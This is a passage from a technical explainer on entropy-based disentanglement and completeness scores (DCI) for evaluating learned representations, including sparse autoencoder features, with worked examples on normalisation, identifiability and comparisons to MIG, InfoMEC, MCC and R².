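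In practice few rows are exactly zero, because a forest occasionally splits on irrelevant features. Suppose each of the 12 extra features has an importance of 0.001 for every concept. Each one's importance is spread equally across the concepts, so it scores 0. But together the 12 features hold only about 1% of the total importance, so D falls only from 0.741 to 0.732. The plain mean would again fall to 0.18.

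Each irrelevant feature gets little weight, but a large dictionary can have enough of them for their combined weight to affect D. Suppose the worked example had 16,380 more features, for a total of 16,384, and each added feature had an importance of 0.0001 for every concept. After the columns are rescaled to sum to 1, these irrelevant features hold 62% of the importance, and D falls to 0.28. If the same total noise were distributed so that each irrelevant feature had an importance of 0.0003 for one concept and none for the others, each would score 1 and D would rise to 0.90, although the four useful features are unchanged. This is one reason to check how a probe distributes small importances before trusting the D of a sparse autoencoder.

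The guessing game that introduced entropy also makes the weighted average less arbitrary. Suppose the first person now draws a single cell of R, with probability proportional to its entry, and announces the feature but not the concept. The draw lands on feature i with probability ρ_i, and the remaining uncertainty about the concept is the entropy of that feature's shares. The average of this uncertainty over many draws, as a fraction of its maximum, is 1 − D. If every column sums to 1, all concepts are equally likely before the announcement, and D is the fraction of the uncertainty about the concept that knowing the feature removes. In the worked example, that fraction is 74%.

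Mueller and colleagues define D_i for each feature but don't say how to combine the values into one score. They say they based their implementation directly on that of Eastwood and colleagues, which suggests a weighted average. For an SAE, weighted and unweighted averages differ greatly, since most of its features may have nothing to do with voice, tense, sentiment or domain.

### Three conventions for scaling and averaging

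In the worked example, each column of the matrix summed to 1. Not every version of the method requires this, and three published versions treat the column totals differently.

| | Scale of R | Weight of feature i in D | Overall C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastwood and Williams, 2018 | As the probe yields it | Row total ÷ total of R | An average, with no formula |
| Eastwood and colleagues, 2023 | Each column sums to 1 | Row total ÷ K | Plain mean of the C_j |
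| Joshi and colleagues, 2026 | Any non-negative values | Row total ÷ total of R | Mean of the C_j, weighted by column total |

The three versions agree when all the columns have the same total. The total of a column-normalised R is K, so dividing by K is the same as dividing by the total of R, and weighting concepts by equal column totals gives a plain mean. If the column totals are unequal, the C_j are still the same in all three versions because their formula divides by the column total, but the D_i can differ. The entries in a row come from different columns, so doubling one column changes the shares in every row that uses it.

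Whether the difference matters depends on the probe. The split fractions that Eastwood and Williams take from a forest sum to 1 in each column automatically, but the absolute weights of their lasso do not. In their teapot experiment, the lasso and the forest therefore differed in the scaling of R as well as in the probe and the importance measure. On the β-VAE, for example, the lasso predicted the horizontal viewing angle badly, with an error of 0.80. At that error, a lasso that relied on a single feature could give it a weight of at most about 0.6, compared with close to 1 for a nearly perfect prediction. The angle therefore has less than a fifth of the influence on D under the lasso, although it is one of five factors and has a full fifth under the forest.

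The column totals of a lasso depend on how many features carry a concept, which is a less sensible basis for its influence than how well it is predicted. Suppose the features are standardised and independent, the prediction is perfect, and the penalty is negligible. The squares of the weights in each column then sum to 1. A concept carried by one feature has a single weight of 1, while a concept carried equally by four features has four weights of 0.5, which total 2. Splitting a concept equally over four features therefore doubles its influence on D, and also on C in the version by Joshi and colleagues.

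With five features and these two concepts, the first concept has a C_j of 1 and the second a C_j of 0.14. The plain mean is 0.57. The weighted mean gives the split concept twice the weight of the other and comes to 0.43. Both are correct, but a reader who compared them across papers would mistake a difference in averaging for a difference in completeness.

### A concept that is not there

Column totals matter most when the representation does not encode one of the concepts. Suppose there are two features and two concepts. The first feature encodes the first concept, neither feature encodes the second, and the probe for the second concept picks up a little noise from both.

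| | Concept 1, raw | Concept 2, raw | Concept 1, columns sum to 1 | Concept 2, columns sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the raw importances, feature 1 has 99% of its importance on the first concept and scores 0.91. Feature 2 has all of its tiny importance on the second concept and scores 1, but its weight is only about 1%, so the overall D is 0.91.

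Column normalisation multiplies the noise by 50. Feature 1 now has shares of two thirds and one third, and its score drops to 0.08. Feature 2 still scores 1, and its weight rises to 25%. The overall D is 0.31, and most of it comes from feature 2, which encodes nothing.

| | D_1 | D_2 | Overall D | C, plain mean | C, weighted by column total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw importances | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
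| Columns sum to 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The raw version looks better in this example, since feature 1 does encode a single concept. But with raw importances, D can be high even when features and concepts are unrelated, merely because one column is much larger than the other. About 98% of the importance in the raw matrix belongs to the first concept. If both features had exactly that mix, 98% and 2%, knowing which feature was involved would reveal nothing about the concept, yet each feature would still score 0.85. Column normalisation prevents this, because any matrix whose rows all have the same mix scores 0 once its columns sum to 1.

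The raw version also fails to penalise missing concepts. Joshi and colleagues prove that if a representation perfectly encodes some independent concepts and omits the others, both of their weighted scores approach 1 as the number of examples grows. This happens because the importances for an omitted concept shrink towards zero, and its weight shrinks with them. The proof only works if column totals can shrink. Column normalisation scales even a nearly empty column back up to 1, so under the 2023 convention an omitted concept keeps its full influence but contributes only noise. In controlled tests with dropped concepts, the scores also depend on the probe.

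Under either convention, the scores should be reported with the accuracy of each probe. If the representation omits a concept, a lasso with a strong penalty may set every weight for that concept to zero, and column normalisation then divides zero by zero. The safest procedure is probably to remove the columns of concepts that the probes cannot predict, normalise the remaining columns, and report which concepts were removed. Removing a column lowers K, so the logarithms need a new base. In the two-concept example, only one concept would be left, and D would have no meaning because it measures whether a feature favours some concepts over others.

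### What happens without row normalisation

Column normalisation is a convention that researchers can defend either using or omitting, whereas row normalisation is part of the definition of D_i, because entropy is defined on shares that sum to 1. The two are easy to confuse, since a matrix whose columns sum to 1 already looks normalised.

Suppose a representation has 1,000 features and four concepts, and every feature is equally important for every concept. Each column sums to 1, so every entry is 0.001. Each feature is as entangled as it can be. Its shares are 0.25 each and its correct score is 0. Putting the raw entries into the entropy formula instead gives

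1 + 4 × 0.001 × log₄ 0.001 = 1 − 0.004 × 4.98 ≈ 0.98

The "entropy" is tiny because the four entries are tiny, summing to 0.004. The error grows with the number of features.

| Features | Each entry | Without row normalisation | Correct D_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 64 | 0.0156 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 16,384 | 0.00006 | 0.998 | 0 |

With four features and four concepts, the rows in this example happen to sum to 1, so the mistake has no effect and a researcher testing the code on such a small case would not notice it. At the size of an SAE, the same code would give a completely entangled representation an almost perfect score.

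Skipping row normalisation also lowers the scores of pure features. A feature with 30% of the importance for tense and none for anything else should score 1, but it instead scores 1 + 0.3 × log₄ 0.3, or 0.74. This is lower than the scores of the entangled features in the 1,000-feature example.

In the main text of Mueller and colleagues, the formula for D_i takes the entropy of the entries R_ij directly. The importances for each concept sum to 1, according to a footnote, and the base of the logarithm is not stated. Their appendix gives a different formula, which first divides each row by its total, as Eastwood and colleagues do. The two formulas give different scores for almost every matrix. Mueller and colleagues say their implementation follows the 2023 one, which suggests they used the appendix formula, but the released code would settle which formula produced the reported scores. This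 is worth checking because their central finding on this measure is that SAE features have high disentanglement, and the main-text formula would tend to give large representations high scores regardless of how entangled the features were.

The main-text formula for C_j doesn't have this problem, because the columns already sum to 1 and so the entries are the shares. It omits only the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, a concept spread evenly over ten features would score 1 − ln 10, or about −1.30, so a negative score probably means the base is wrong.

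A related coding mistake is to overwrite R with its row shares and then compute the weights from the overwritten matrix. Every row then sums to 1, so every feature gets a weight of 1/L, and the weighted average becomes the plain mean, including its problems with dead features.

### Effective numbers of concepts and features

A D_i of 0.59 is hard to picture. Eastwood and Williams describe D as quantifying how many concepts a feature captures and C as quantifying how many features capture a concept, and a simple conversion turns both scores into such counts:

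concepts per feature = K^(1 − D_i)

features per concept = L^(1 − C_j)

The exponent 1 − D_i is the entropy to base K, so raising K to that power undoes the logarithm. If a feature's importance is split equally among m concepts, its entropy is log_K m and the conversion returns m. For unequal shares, it returns the number of equal shares that would have the same entropy. Language modelling researchers call this quantity perplexity.

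In the worked example, the effective number of concepts is exactly 1 for feature 1, 1.57 each for features 2 and 3, and 1.42 for feature 4. The effective number of features is 1.38 for tense, 2 for sentiment and 1.89 for domain. The conversion also explains an odd result from the first section, where a feature with 70% of its importance on voice and 10% on each of three other concepts scored lower than a feature split equally between two. The first has an effective number of 2.6 concepts and the second has 2.

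Unlike D_i, effective numbers do not depend on how many concepts the researcher has labelled. A feature split equally between two concepts always has an effective number of 2, but its D_i is 0 when those are the only two labelled, 0.37 when there are three, 0.5 when there are four and 0.70 when there are ten. Labelling more concepts that the feature ignores raises its D_i even though the feature hasn't changed.

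This makes scores from different data sets awkward to compare. Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li (2026), in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, trained image models with ten features on Cars3D, which has three labelled factors, and on Shapes3D, which contains rendered geometric shapes and has six. Their better variant scores 0.357 on Cars3D and 0.828 on Shapes3D. Assuming logarithms to base K, those scores correspond to about 2.0 and 1.4 factors per feature. The paper's table labels the scores "DCI", and only the text identifies them as disentanglement scores. A single number with that label usually means D alone.

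Converting an overall score gives a geometric average of effective numbers, taken over the features for K^(1 − D) and over the concepts for L^(1 − C). If one concept takes up a single feature and another takes up 100, the conversion gives 10, while the ordinary average is 50.5. It is better to convert each C_j separately and show the distribution.

The overall scores do have one exact relationship, provided the columns sum to 1. The weights ρ_i have an entropy of their own, and therefore an effective number, which says how many features are substantially in use. It satisfies

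features in use = K^D × L^(1 − C)

For the worked example, the right-hand side is 2.26 × 1.74, or 3.92, close to the four features in the matrix. Since D is at most 1, the factor K^D is at most K. If a representation's importance is spread over 400 features and there are four concepts, it must therefore average at least 100 features per concept, even if every feature is pure. With many features and few labelled concepts, the number of features per concept can be low only if the probes assign little or no importance to most features.

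### Completeness and the size of the dictionary

The size of a representation affects C in the same way that the number of concepts affects D. If a concept is spread evenly over ten features in an SAE with 16,384, its entropy is log 10 / log 16,384, or about 0.24. C_j is then 0.76, which looks like fairly good completeness even though the concept is split into ten pieces. The table gives C_j for other degrees of splitting and other representation sizes. A size of 10 matches the teapot models, 512 is the width of the small layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, and 34 million is roughly the size of the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

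| Features sharing the concept equally | L = 10 | L = 512 | L = 16,384 | L = 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 100 | – | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

A concept spread over 100 features in the largest SAE scores higher than one spread over ten neurons in the 512-neuron layer or one shared by two features in a teapot model. A C of 0.5 always corresponds to a spread over the square root of L features, which is about 3 features in a representation of ten, 128 in one of 16,384 and more than 5,800 in one of 34 million. So if an SAE has a higher C than the neurons it was trained on, its size may be the only reason. A lower C for the SAE is stronger evidence of splitting, because its larger size tends to raise C.

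Dead features raise C for the same reason. They don't help predict anything, but they count towards L. Adding 12 dead features to the worked example leaves every importance unchanged and quadruples L from 4 to 16. The entropies used for C halve, so C rises from 0.60 to 0.80, while D stays at 0.74. Eastwood and Williams noticed something similar in their own results. InfoGAN had the highest completeness of the four models, and they observe that several dead or redundant features, three of its ten, make that score possible. Counting these three features in L has only a small effect. If the three had no importance and were left out of L, InfoGAN's C would fall from 0.87 to about 0.85 with the forest and from 0.72 to about 0.67 with the lasso, and it would still rank first.

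In an SAE the choice can matter more, because many features may never activate on the labelled sentences. A researcher can count every feature in L or only the active ones. If 1,000 of 16,384 features are active, a concept spread evenly over ten of them has a C_j of 0.76 when L counts every feature and 0.67 when it counts only the active ones. Papers should state which count they used. The effective number of features is 10 either way, so it is better for comparing dictionaries.

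It also shows changes that can occur while C stays constant. Bricken and colleagues saw concepts split into more features as they trained larger SAEs, and this splitting need not lower C. If C stayed at 0.76 while a dictionary grew from 16,384 features to 34 million, the number of features per concept would have risen from 10 to about 60.

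## What would a perfect score prove?

D and C depend only on how the probes divide importance among the features, so both can equal 1 even when the probes predict poorly. Suppose one feature copies the tense label and another copies a positive-or-negative sentiment label, but each has 40% of its values flipped at random. The best probe for tense uses only the first feature and the best probe for sentiment uses only the second, so D and C are both 1. Yet each probe is right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

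Perfect values of D and C therefore prove little on their own. If the framework's two measures of prediction, informativeness and explicitness, are also perfect, the four scores together can prove that the features are the concepts themselves, apart from their order and sign. This proof holds only under certain conditions, and sparse autoencoders fail at least one of them.

### Informativeness

Informativeness, I, is how accurately a probe predicts its concept on new data. Eastwood and Williams report it as a prediction error, so lower is better. Mueller and colleagues use one minus the probe's average loss, so the best score is 1.

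The scale of I depends on the choice of loss. If the root-mean-square error is 0.80 times the error from always guessing the average, I is 0.20 if one subtracts that ratio from 1 and 0.36 if one squares the ratio first. If I is accuracy, a useless representation scores 0.5 on a balanced two-valued concept such as tense and 0.25 on domain, which has four values.

I also depends on the probe. In the teapot experiment, for example, the two probes had very different errors on the vertical viewing angle:

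| Model | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| InfoGAN | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The VAE seems to contain less information about this angle than PCA does when measured with the lasso, but much more when measured with the forest. The VAE represents the angle in a form that a weighted sum of its features cannot extract. InfoGAN represents the angle almost linearly, so the lasso predicts it nearly as well as the forest does.

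Eastwood and Williams conclude that a linear probe's error partly measures how a representation arranges its information, so informativeness (I) overlaps somewhat with disentanglement (D). The overlap shrinks as the probe's capacity (the range of functions it can fit) grows. They therefore consider the forest's error the better measure of informativeness. But this choice discards a real difference between the VAE and InfoGAN, which explicitness was introduced to measure.

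### Explicitness and the loss-capacity curve

To measure explicitness, E, a researcher trains probes of increasing capacity on the same features and plots each probe's test loss against its capacity to get the loss-capacity curve. Capacity might be the number of hidden units in a neural network or the depth of the trees in a forest. The area between the curve and the horizontal line at its lowest loss is large if the loss falls slowly and zero if the smallest probe already does as well as any other. E is one minus the ratio of this area to a reference value.

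Here are three invented curves, with losses scaled so that always guessing the average gives a loss of 1. The reference value is the area of the triangle under a straight line that falls from a loss of 1 to the best loss.

| Representation | Loss at capacity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area above best loss | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
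| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

A and B contain the same information, but extracting it from B requires a larger probe. C contains little information, but its E is perfect because larger probes extract nothing more. A high E therefore means little without a high I.

E also depends on the range of probes. If the researcher extended the capacity axis from 5 to 9 and the loss of B stayed at 0.1, the area above the best loss would not change, but the triangle would double in area. E would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, although the representation is the same. Two values of E are comparable only if they come from the same series of probes.

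A related approach varies the amount of training data and keeps the probe fixed. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) plots loss against the number of labelled examples and shows that several older measures can be read off this curve. Ordinary validation loss is its height at one data set size, and minimum description length, which measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, is the area under it up to that size. The two kinds of curve can give different results. If one feature out of 34 million equals the tense label, a linear probe with a single non-zero weight is enough, so E is 1. But finding that feature may take many labelled sentences, because many other features will match a small set of labels by chance.

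The framework's last measure, size, is the number of concepts divided by the number of features (K/L). It is 1 when the two numbers are equal, 0.5 for the teapot models, and about 0.0002 for a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and four labelled concepts. Mueller and colleagues leave size out of their evaluation.

### A mixture that loses nothing

High I and E do not imply high D. Suppose tense and sentiment each take the values −1 and 1, equally often and independently, and a representation has two features:

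f₁ = tense + sentiment

f₂ = tense − sentiment

Both features depend equally on both concepts, but a linear probe recovers each concept exactly, because tense is (f₁ + f₂)/2 and sentiment is (f₁ − f₂)/2. I and E are therefore 1. Every weight has an absolute value of ½, so every entry of R is ½ after column normalisation, and D and C are 0.

Whether this representation is bad depends on its use. A model that takes these features as input can undo the mixture with one layer of weights, but a person who reads f₁ as a tense detector will be wrong on half the sentences, because f₁ is 0 whenever the two concepts have opposite values.

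### From perfect scores to recovered concepts

Recovering the true concepts is called identifiability, and it always allows certain differences between the learned features and the concepts. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three standard lists of allowed differences. The strictest allows only changes of order and scale. The next also allows each feature to be a smooth invertible function of its concept, such as its cube. The loosest allows any invertible linear mixture, including the one above.

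Eastwood and colleagues connected the scores to these classes in 2023. The first step is a counting argument about R, for a representation with as many features as concepts:

1. If C = 1, every column has exactly one non-zero entry. The columns sum to 1, so that entry is 1.
2. If D = 1, no row has more than one non-zero entry.
3. The K non-zero entries must therefore lie in K different rows. With L = K, this leaves no blank rows.

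R is then a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row and column. It pairs every concept with its own feature, but the damaged features at the start of this section would also produce a permutation matrix. The next step uses I.

With linear probes and I = 1, each concept equals a weighted sum of the features. If importances are absolute weights, each sum has only one non-zero weight because the importance matrix is a permutation matrix, so each concept is a multiple of a single feature. The concepts and features are standardised to a standard deviation of 1, so the multiple must be 1 or −1, and the features are therefore the same as the concepts up to order and sign.

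With nonlinear probes, the same reasoning shows that each concept is a function of a single feature. If that function is invertible, the feature is also a function of the concept alone, so the features match the concepts up to order and an element-wise change. If only I and E are perfect, the concepts are linear combinations of the features. These combinations are invertible if L = K and no concepts are redundant.

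| Perfect scores, with L = K | Recovery up to | Example with concepts a and b |
|---|---|---|
| D, C, I and E | Order and sign | (−b, a) |
| D, C and I | Order and element-wise change | (b³, −a) |
| I and E | Invertible linear map | (a + b, a − b) |

These results are about one trained representation, so a perfect score doesn't show that a second training run would find the same features. The standard in identifiability theory is usually stronger. The definitions that Mueller and colleagues quote require every solution in a class of models to agree up to the allowed changes.

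### When an importance of zero is misleading

The proof assumes that R_ij is zero only when probe j does not use feature i. Absolute linear weights meet this condition, but SAGE values may not, because a feature can improve predictions on some examples and worsen them on others, and these effects can cancel.

For example, suppose a and b are independent concepts with mean 0 and variance 1, and the features are f₁ = a + b and f₂ = b. The probe f₁ − f₂ recovers a exactly and uses both features. Before SAGE reveals any feature, the probe predicts 0 and its mean squared error is 1.

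If f₂ comes first, the prediction becomes −b and the error rises from 1 to 2, so f₂ contributes −1. If f₂ comes second, it lowers the error from 1 to 0 and contributes +1. Its average contribution is 0, so f₁ gets all the credit for predicting a. The probe for b uses only f₂. R is therefore a permutation matrix and D, C, I and E are all 1, even though half the variance of f₁ comes from b.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), which introduced SAGE, shows that SAGE values are the best additive approximation, by weighted least squares, to the predictive power of every subset of features. Because this approximation gives each feature only one number, it cannot represent the fact that f₂ is harmful alone but necessary alongside f₁.

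SAGE as used so far fills in hidden features with values from the whole data set. Conditional SAGE instead uses values that are plausible given the revealed features. It detects the mixture in this example, but it can also give importance to a feature that the output doesn't depend on. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, simulated two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.6 and an output that depended only on the first. Conditional SAGE also gave importance to the second, because the second carries some information about the first. A perfect representation of correlated concepts would therefore score as entangled.

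The table gives D for two representations, assuming normally distributed concepts and exact linear probes. The first has one exact copy of each of two concepts, a and b, with a correlation of 0.6, so D should be 1. The second is the pair (a + b, b), so D should be lower.

| Importance measure | D, exact copies | D, (a + b, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute linear weights | 1 | 0.38 |
| SAGE, values from the whole data set | 1 | 1 |
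| SAGE, conditional | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Only the linear weights give acceptable results in both cases. A claim of identifiability based on SAGE importances needs a further check, such as the correlation of each feature with the concepts it supposedly ignores.

### Probes that use thresholds

The nonlinear result also fails if the probe's function isn't invertible. For example, we can pair the earlier feature, whose activation is 2 for past tense plus 1 for negative sentiment, with a feature that responds only to negative sentiment. One decision tree predicts tense by thresholding the first feature at 1.5, and another predicts sentiment by thresholding the second. Each tree uses one feature and makes no errors, so D, C and I are all 1. But the first feature still varies with sentiment, which the scores miss because the threshold removes that variation from the prediction.

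This is a particular problem for language. Tense has two values, while an SAE feature can have any non-negative activation, so a probe for tense generally maps many activations to the same answer and cannot be invertible. The linear result has a similar gap. Its proof requires the label to equal a weighted sum of the features, but Mueller and colleagues describe I as classification accuracy, and a perfect classifier only has to put each sentence on the correct side of a boundary. Voice, tense, sentiment and domain are all discrete, and Joshi and colleagues say their analysis of identifiability metrics does not cover discrete concepts.

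### More features than concepts

Sparse autoencoders also violate the condition L = K, often by a factor of thousands. Part of the counting argument still holds. If D = C = 1 and L is larger than K, R still has K rows with a single 1, and the other rows are all zeros. Joshi and colleagues extend the definition of identifiability to this case by asking whether some set of K features recovers the concepts and ignoring the rest.

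Perfect scores constrain only the features that the probes use. Suppose a representation has one pure feature for tense and another for sentiment, and we add a third feature equal to their sum. A lasso with a small penalty gives the third feature no weight, because the pure features make the same predictions with smaller total weight. All four scores are still 1, although one of the three features is entangled. So in an overcomplete representation, perfect scores would show that good features exist and which ones they are, but would not support the claim that a typical feature represents one concept.

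I = E = 1 also proves less when there are more features (L) than concepts (K). The concepts are linear functions of the features, but four labels aren't enough to reconstruct thousands of features, so no invertible map connects the two. Mueller and colleagues describe high I and E in SAEs as identification up to a linear transformation. For these representations, that means linear probes can predict the labelled concepts from the features.

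### Scores close to 1

Measured scores are rarely exactly 1, and the 2023 results include no stated guarantee for scores close to 1. With four concepts, a D of 0.95 could mean that every feature has about 1.3% of its importance on a second concept. It could also mean that 19 of every 20 equally weighted features are important for only one concept, while the twentieth is equally important for all four. The difference matters to someone who plans to use a particular feature.

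Even the first situation may be worse than it sounds. If the importances come from shuffling features under a linear probe, they are proportional to squared weights, so a 1.3% share corresponds to a weight about 11% as large as the main one.

A theory of approximate recovery would have to bound how far each feature can be from its concept. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) proves approximate results for groups of features, where the group as a whole recovers a group of concepts. It leaves individual features, the case that matters for D and C, to future work.

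### Concepts that rule out a perfect score

No continuous representation can achieve perfect completeness for a circular concept, such as the horizontal angle of a teapot. A single feature that varied smoothly with the image would return to its starting value after a full turn, so it would give two different angles the same value. The representation therefore needs at least two features to encode the angle.

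The best C for such a concept is therefore below 1 if both features share the importance. With ten features and an even split between two of them, it is 0.70. Eastwood and Williams report 0.59 for InfoGAN with the forest, equivalent to an even split across about 2.6 features, against at least 0.91 for the other four factors. InfoGAN's three main features for the angle resemble a sine, a cosine and a step function. The β-VAE scores only 0.28, equivalent to about 5.2 features, which is much more splitting than the circle requires.

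With a lasso, C can fail to show the problem. For an angle spread evenly over a full turn and measured from 0° to 360°, the cosine has no linear correlation with the angle, so the lasso uses only the sine and C is 1. This explains the perfect completeness that Carbonneau and colleagues found for sines and cosines with a lasso. But the sine alone leaves an error of about 0.63, so the problem still appears in I.

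D also runs into difficulty when the concepts' distribution looks the same from every direction. For example, two independent, normally distributed concepts with equal variance form a round cloud of points, and rotating the cloud leaves it unchanged. Eastwood and Williams note that if the data depend on a linear combination of such concepts, a model trained without labels can recover them only up to a rotation. I remains valid, but D and C depend on the arbitrary angle of that rotation. With two concepts and importance measured by absolute linear weights, a 15° rotation lowers D from 1 to 0.26.

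A researcher with labels could find the rotation that best aligns the features with the concepts, then score the rotated features. Eastwood and Williams decline to do this because the models they want to evaluate won't have labels when they are used. Rotation is less of a problem for balanced two-valued concepts such as voice and tense. Their four combinations form the corners of a square, and the only rotations that preserve a square are quarter turns, which change only the order and signs of the features.

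### How size affects I and E

Adding features can raise both I and E. I can rise because a handful of features may not have room for everything that varies in an image. E can rise because a wider representation can hold the same information in several forms, and a small probe can use whichever is easiest. Probes based on random Fourier features exploit the same effect by expanding their input into many features, and a wide representation can already provide some of that expansion.

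High I and E are therefore easier to get from a large representation, and neither requires the features to match concepts. High scores for a sparse autoencoder are weak evidence of such a match unless the comparison includes an equally large representation made another way, such as an untrained one.

A high E suggests that other models can use the features easily, since a small model that takes them as input for a later task faces much the same problem as a small probe. But it doesn't show that people can interpret the features. The mixture of tense and sentiment above has perfect explicitness, and a linear model could use it as easily as the separate concepts.

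### What each low score indicates

Mueller and colleagues use the four scores to diagnose why a representation fails to identify its concepts. The informativeness score (I) should come first, because D and C mean very little when they are computed from a failed probe. The last column lists other explanations to rule out before attributing the failure to the representation.

| Low score | Likely fault in the representation | Other possible causes |
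|---|---|---|
| I | The features do not contain the concept | The probe is too weak, or there are too few labelled examples |
| E | The features contain the concept in a form that only a flexible probe can extract | The concept is circular, or the series of probes covers a narrow range of capacities |
| D | Single features represent several concepts | The concepts are correlated, a linear probe uses one feature to cancel part of another, or the concepts are recoverable only up to a rotation |
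| C | One concept is spread over several features | The concept is circular or has several unordered values, or the probe gives small importances to many irrelevant features |

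## How do entropy scores differ from other measures of disentanglement?

D and C are computed by filling in a table that relates features to concepts, then reducing the table to a number. Most other measures follow the same steps with a different table or reduction. Some work along the rows to detect entanglement, some work down the columns to detect splitting, and a few only measure how well the features predict the concepts. A representation can therefore get the best possible score on one measure and the worst on another.

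### Measures based on the largest entry

A precursor of the entropy scores comes from independent component analysis, which tries to separate mixed signals, such as several voices on several microphones, into their sources. Amari and colleagues proposed an index for it in the mid-1990s, for simulations in which the researcher knows the true mixture. Multiplying the estimated unmixing matrix by the true mixing matrix gives a K × K table P, which says how strongly each recovered signal depends on each source. For row i, the Amari index takes

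(|P_i1| + ... + |P_iK|) / (largest |P_ij| in the row) − 1

This value is 0 if the row has a single non-zero entry and K − 1 if all its entries have the same size. The index adds up these values over the rows, does the same for the columns, and usually divides the total by its maximum, 2K(K − 1). A score of 0 means perfect separation. The index rises with both entanglement and splitting, so it can't be used to tell which one is present. It also requires as many signals as sources, which rules out sparse autoencoders.

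The mutual information gap (MIG) uses a table of the mutual information between each feature (row) and each concept (column). For each concept, MIG subtracts the second-highest entry in the column from the highest and divides the result by the concept's entropy. The score is the average over concepts. Like C, MIG detects splitting, but it doesn't detect entanglement, because the same feature can have the highest entry in every column. MIG also requires estimating the mutual information, which Locatello and colleagues do by sorting each feature's values into 20 bins.

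Modularity uses the same table but works along the rows, so it detects entanglement, as D does. The modularity of a feature is

1 − (sum of squares of the other entries in the row) / ((K − 1) × square of the largest entry)

and the overall score is the unweighted average over features.

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) introduced InfoMEC, a set of three scores that roughly parallel D, C and E. InfoM is computed along the rows and InfoC down the columns, while InfoE measures how well probes of very limited capacity predict the concepts. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) gives the formulas. For each feature, InfoM takes the largest entry's share of the row total, subtracts 1/K, and divides by 1 − 1/K, so equal entries score 0. InfoC does the same for columns, with L in place of K.

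The table below shows four of these reductions applied to the same rows. The Amari column shows 1 − (the row's Amari value)/(K − 1), so that 1 is the best score in every column.

| Row, for four concepts | D_i | Modularity | InfoM | Amari, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
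| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only entropy ranks the even split between two concepts above the row with one dominant concept and a long tail. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, treat this behaviour as an error. In their counterexample, each of 11 features has 80% of its importance on its own concept and 2% on each of the ten others. D is 0.60, which they consider too low for features that each capture mainly one concept. If the remaining 20% went to one other concept, D would rise to 0.79, while InfoM is 0.78 in both cases.

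If the ten 2% entries are noise from the probe, the entropy-based score D is too low. If they are real dependences, changing the feature may disturb ten other concepts, and a score based only on the largest entry cannot distinguish one side effect from ten.

### Correlation and R²

Work on identifiability more often uses the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R². *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines MCC for equal numbers of features and concepts, as the highest average absolute correlation that can be reached by pairing each concept with a different feature. For nonlinear relationships, a rank correlation replaces the ordinary one. If there are more features than concepts, the same procedure ignores the unpaired features.

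R² is the fraction of a concept's variance that a prediction accounts for. When linear R² is used to measure recovery, the predictions come from a linear regression of each concept on all the features. A value of 1 means that each concept is a weighted sum of features, so linear R² measures informativeness with a linear probe and can't detect entanglement or splitting.

A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose tense and sentiment are independent, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. Each of three representations has three features, and "noise" means a feature unrelated to both concepts. The values of D and C assume a well-tuned forest.

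| Features | D | C | MIG | MCC | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tense; tense; sentiment | 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 × tense + sentiment; noise; noise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| tense + sentiment; tense − sentiment; noise | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

In the first row, two features duplicate tense, and each score is correct by its own definition. D is 1 because each feature serves one concept. C is the average of 0.37 for tense and 1 for sentiment. The two copies contain the same information about tense, so the gap for tense is 0 and MIG is 0.50. MCC pairs tense with one copy and leaves out the other.

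C and MIG both penalise duplicates, but only C depends on how many there are. In tests by Carbonneau and colleagues where every concept had identical copies, MIG was 0 whether there were two copies or four.

The second representation stores both concepts in one feature. C and MIG are perfect because neither concept is split across features, while D is 0. MCC is 0.45 because one concept has to be matched with noise. It would be 0.67 if both concepts could be matched with the same feature, so papers should state which matching rule they used. The third representation is the mixture from the previous section with a noise feature added, and its linear R² is perfect.

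MCC is more lenient when concepts are correlated. For two concepts a and b with equal variance, and the features 2a + b and a + 2b, MCC is 0.89 if the concepts are independent and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.8. With absolute linear weights as importances, D is 0.08 in both cases. Yao and colleagues claim that MCC reaches 1 for a linear mixture of causally related concepts. That would require perfectly correlated concepts, but their concern is justified because an MCC of 0.98 looks like near-perfect recovery.

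### T-MEX and causally related concepts

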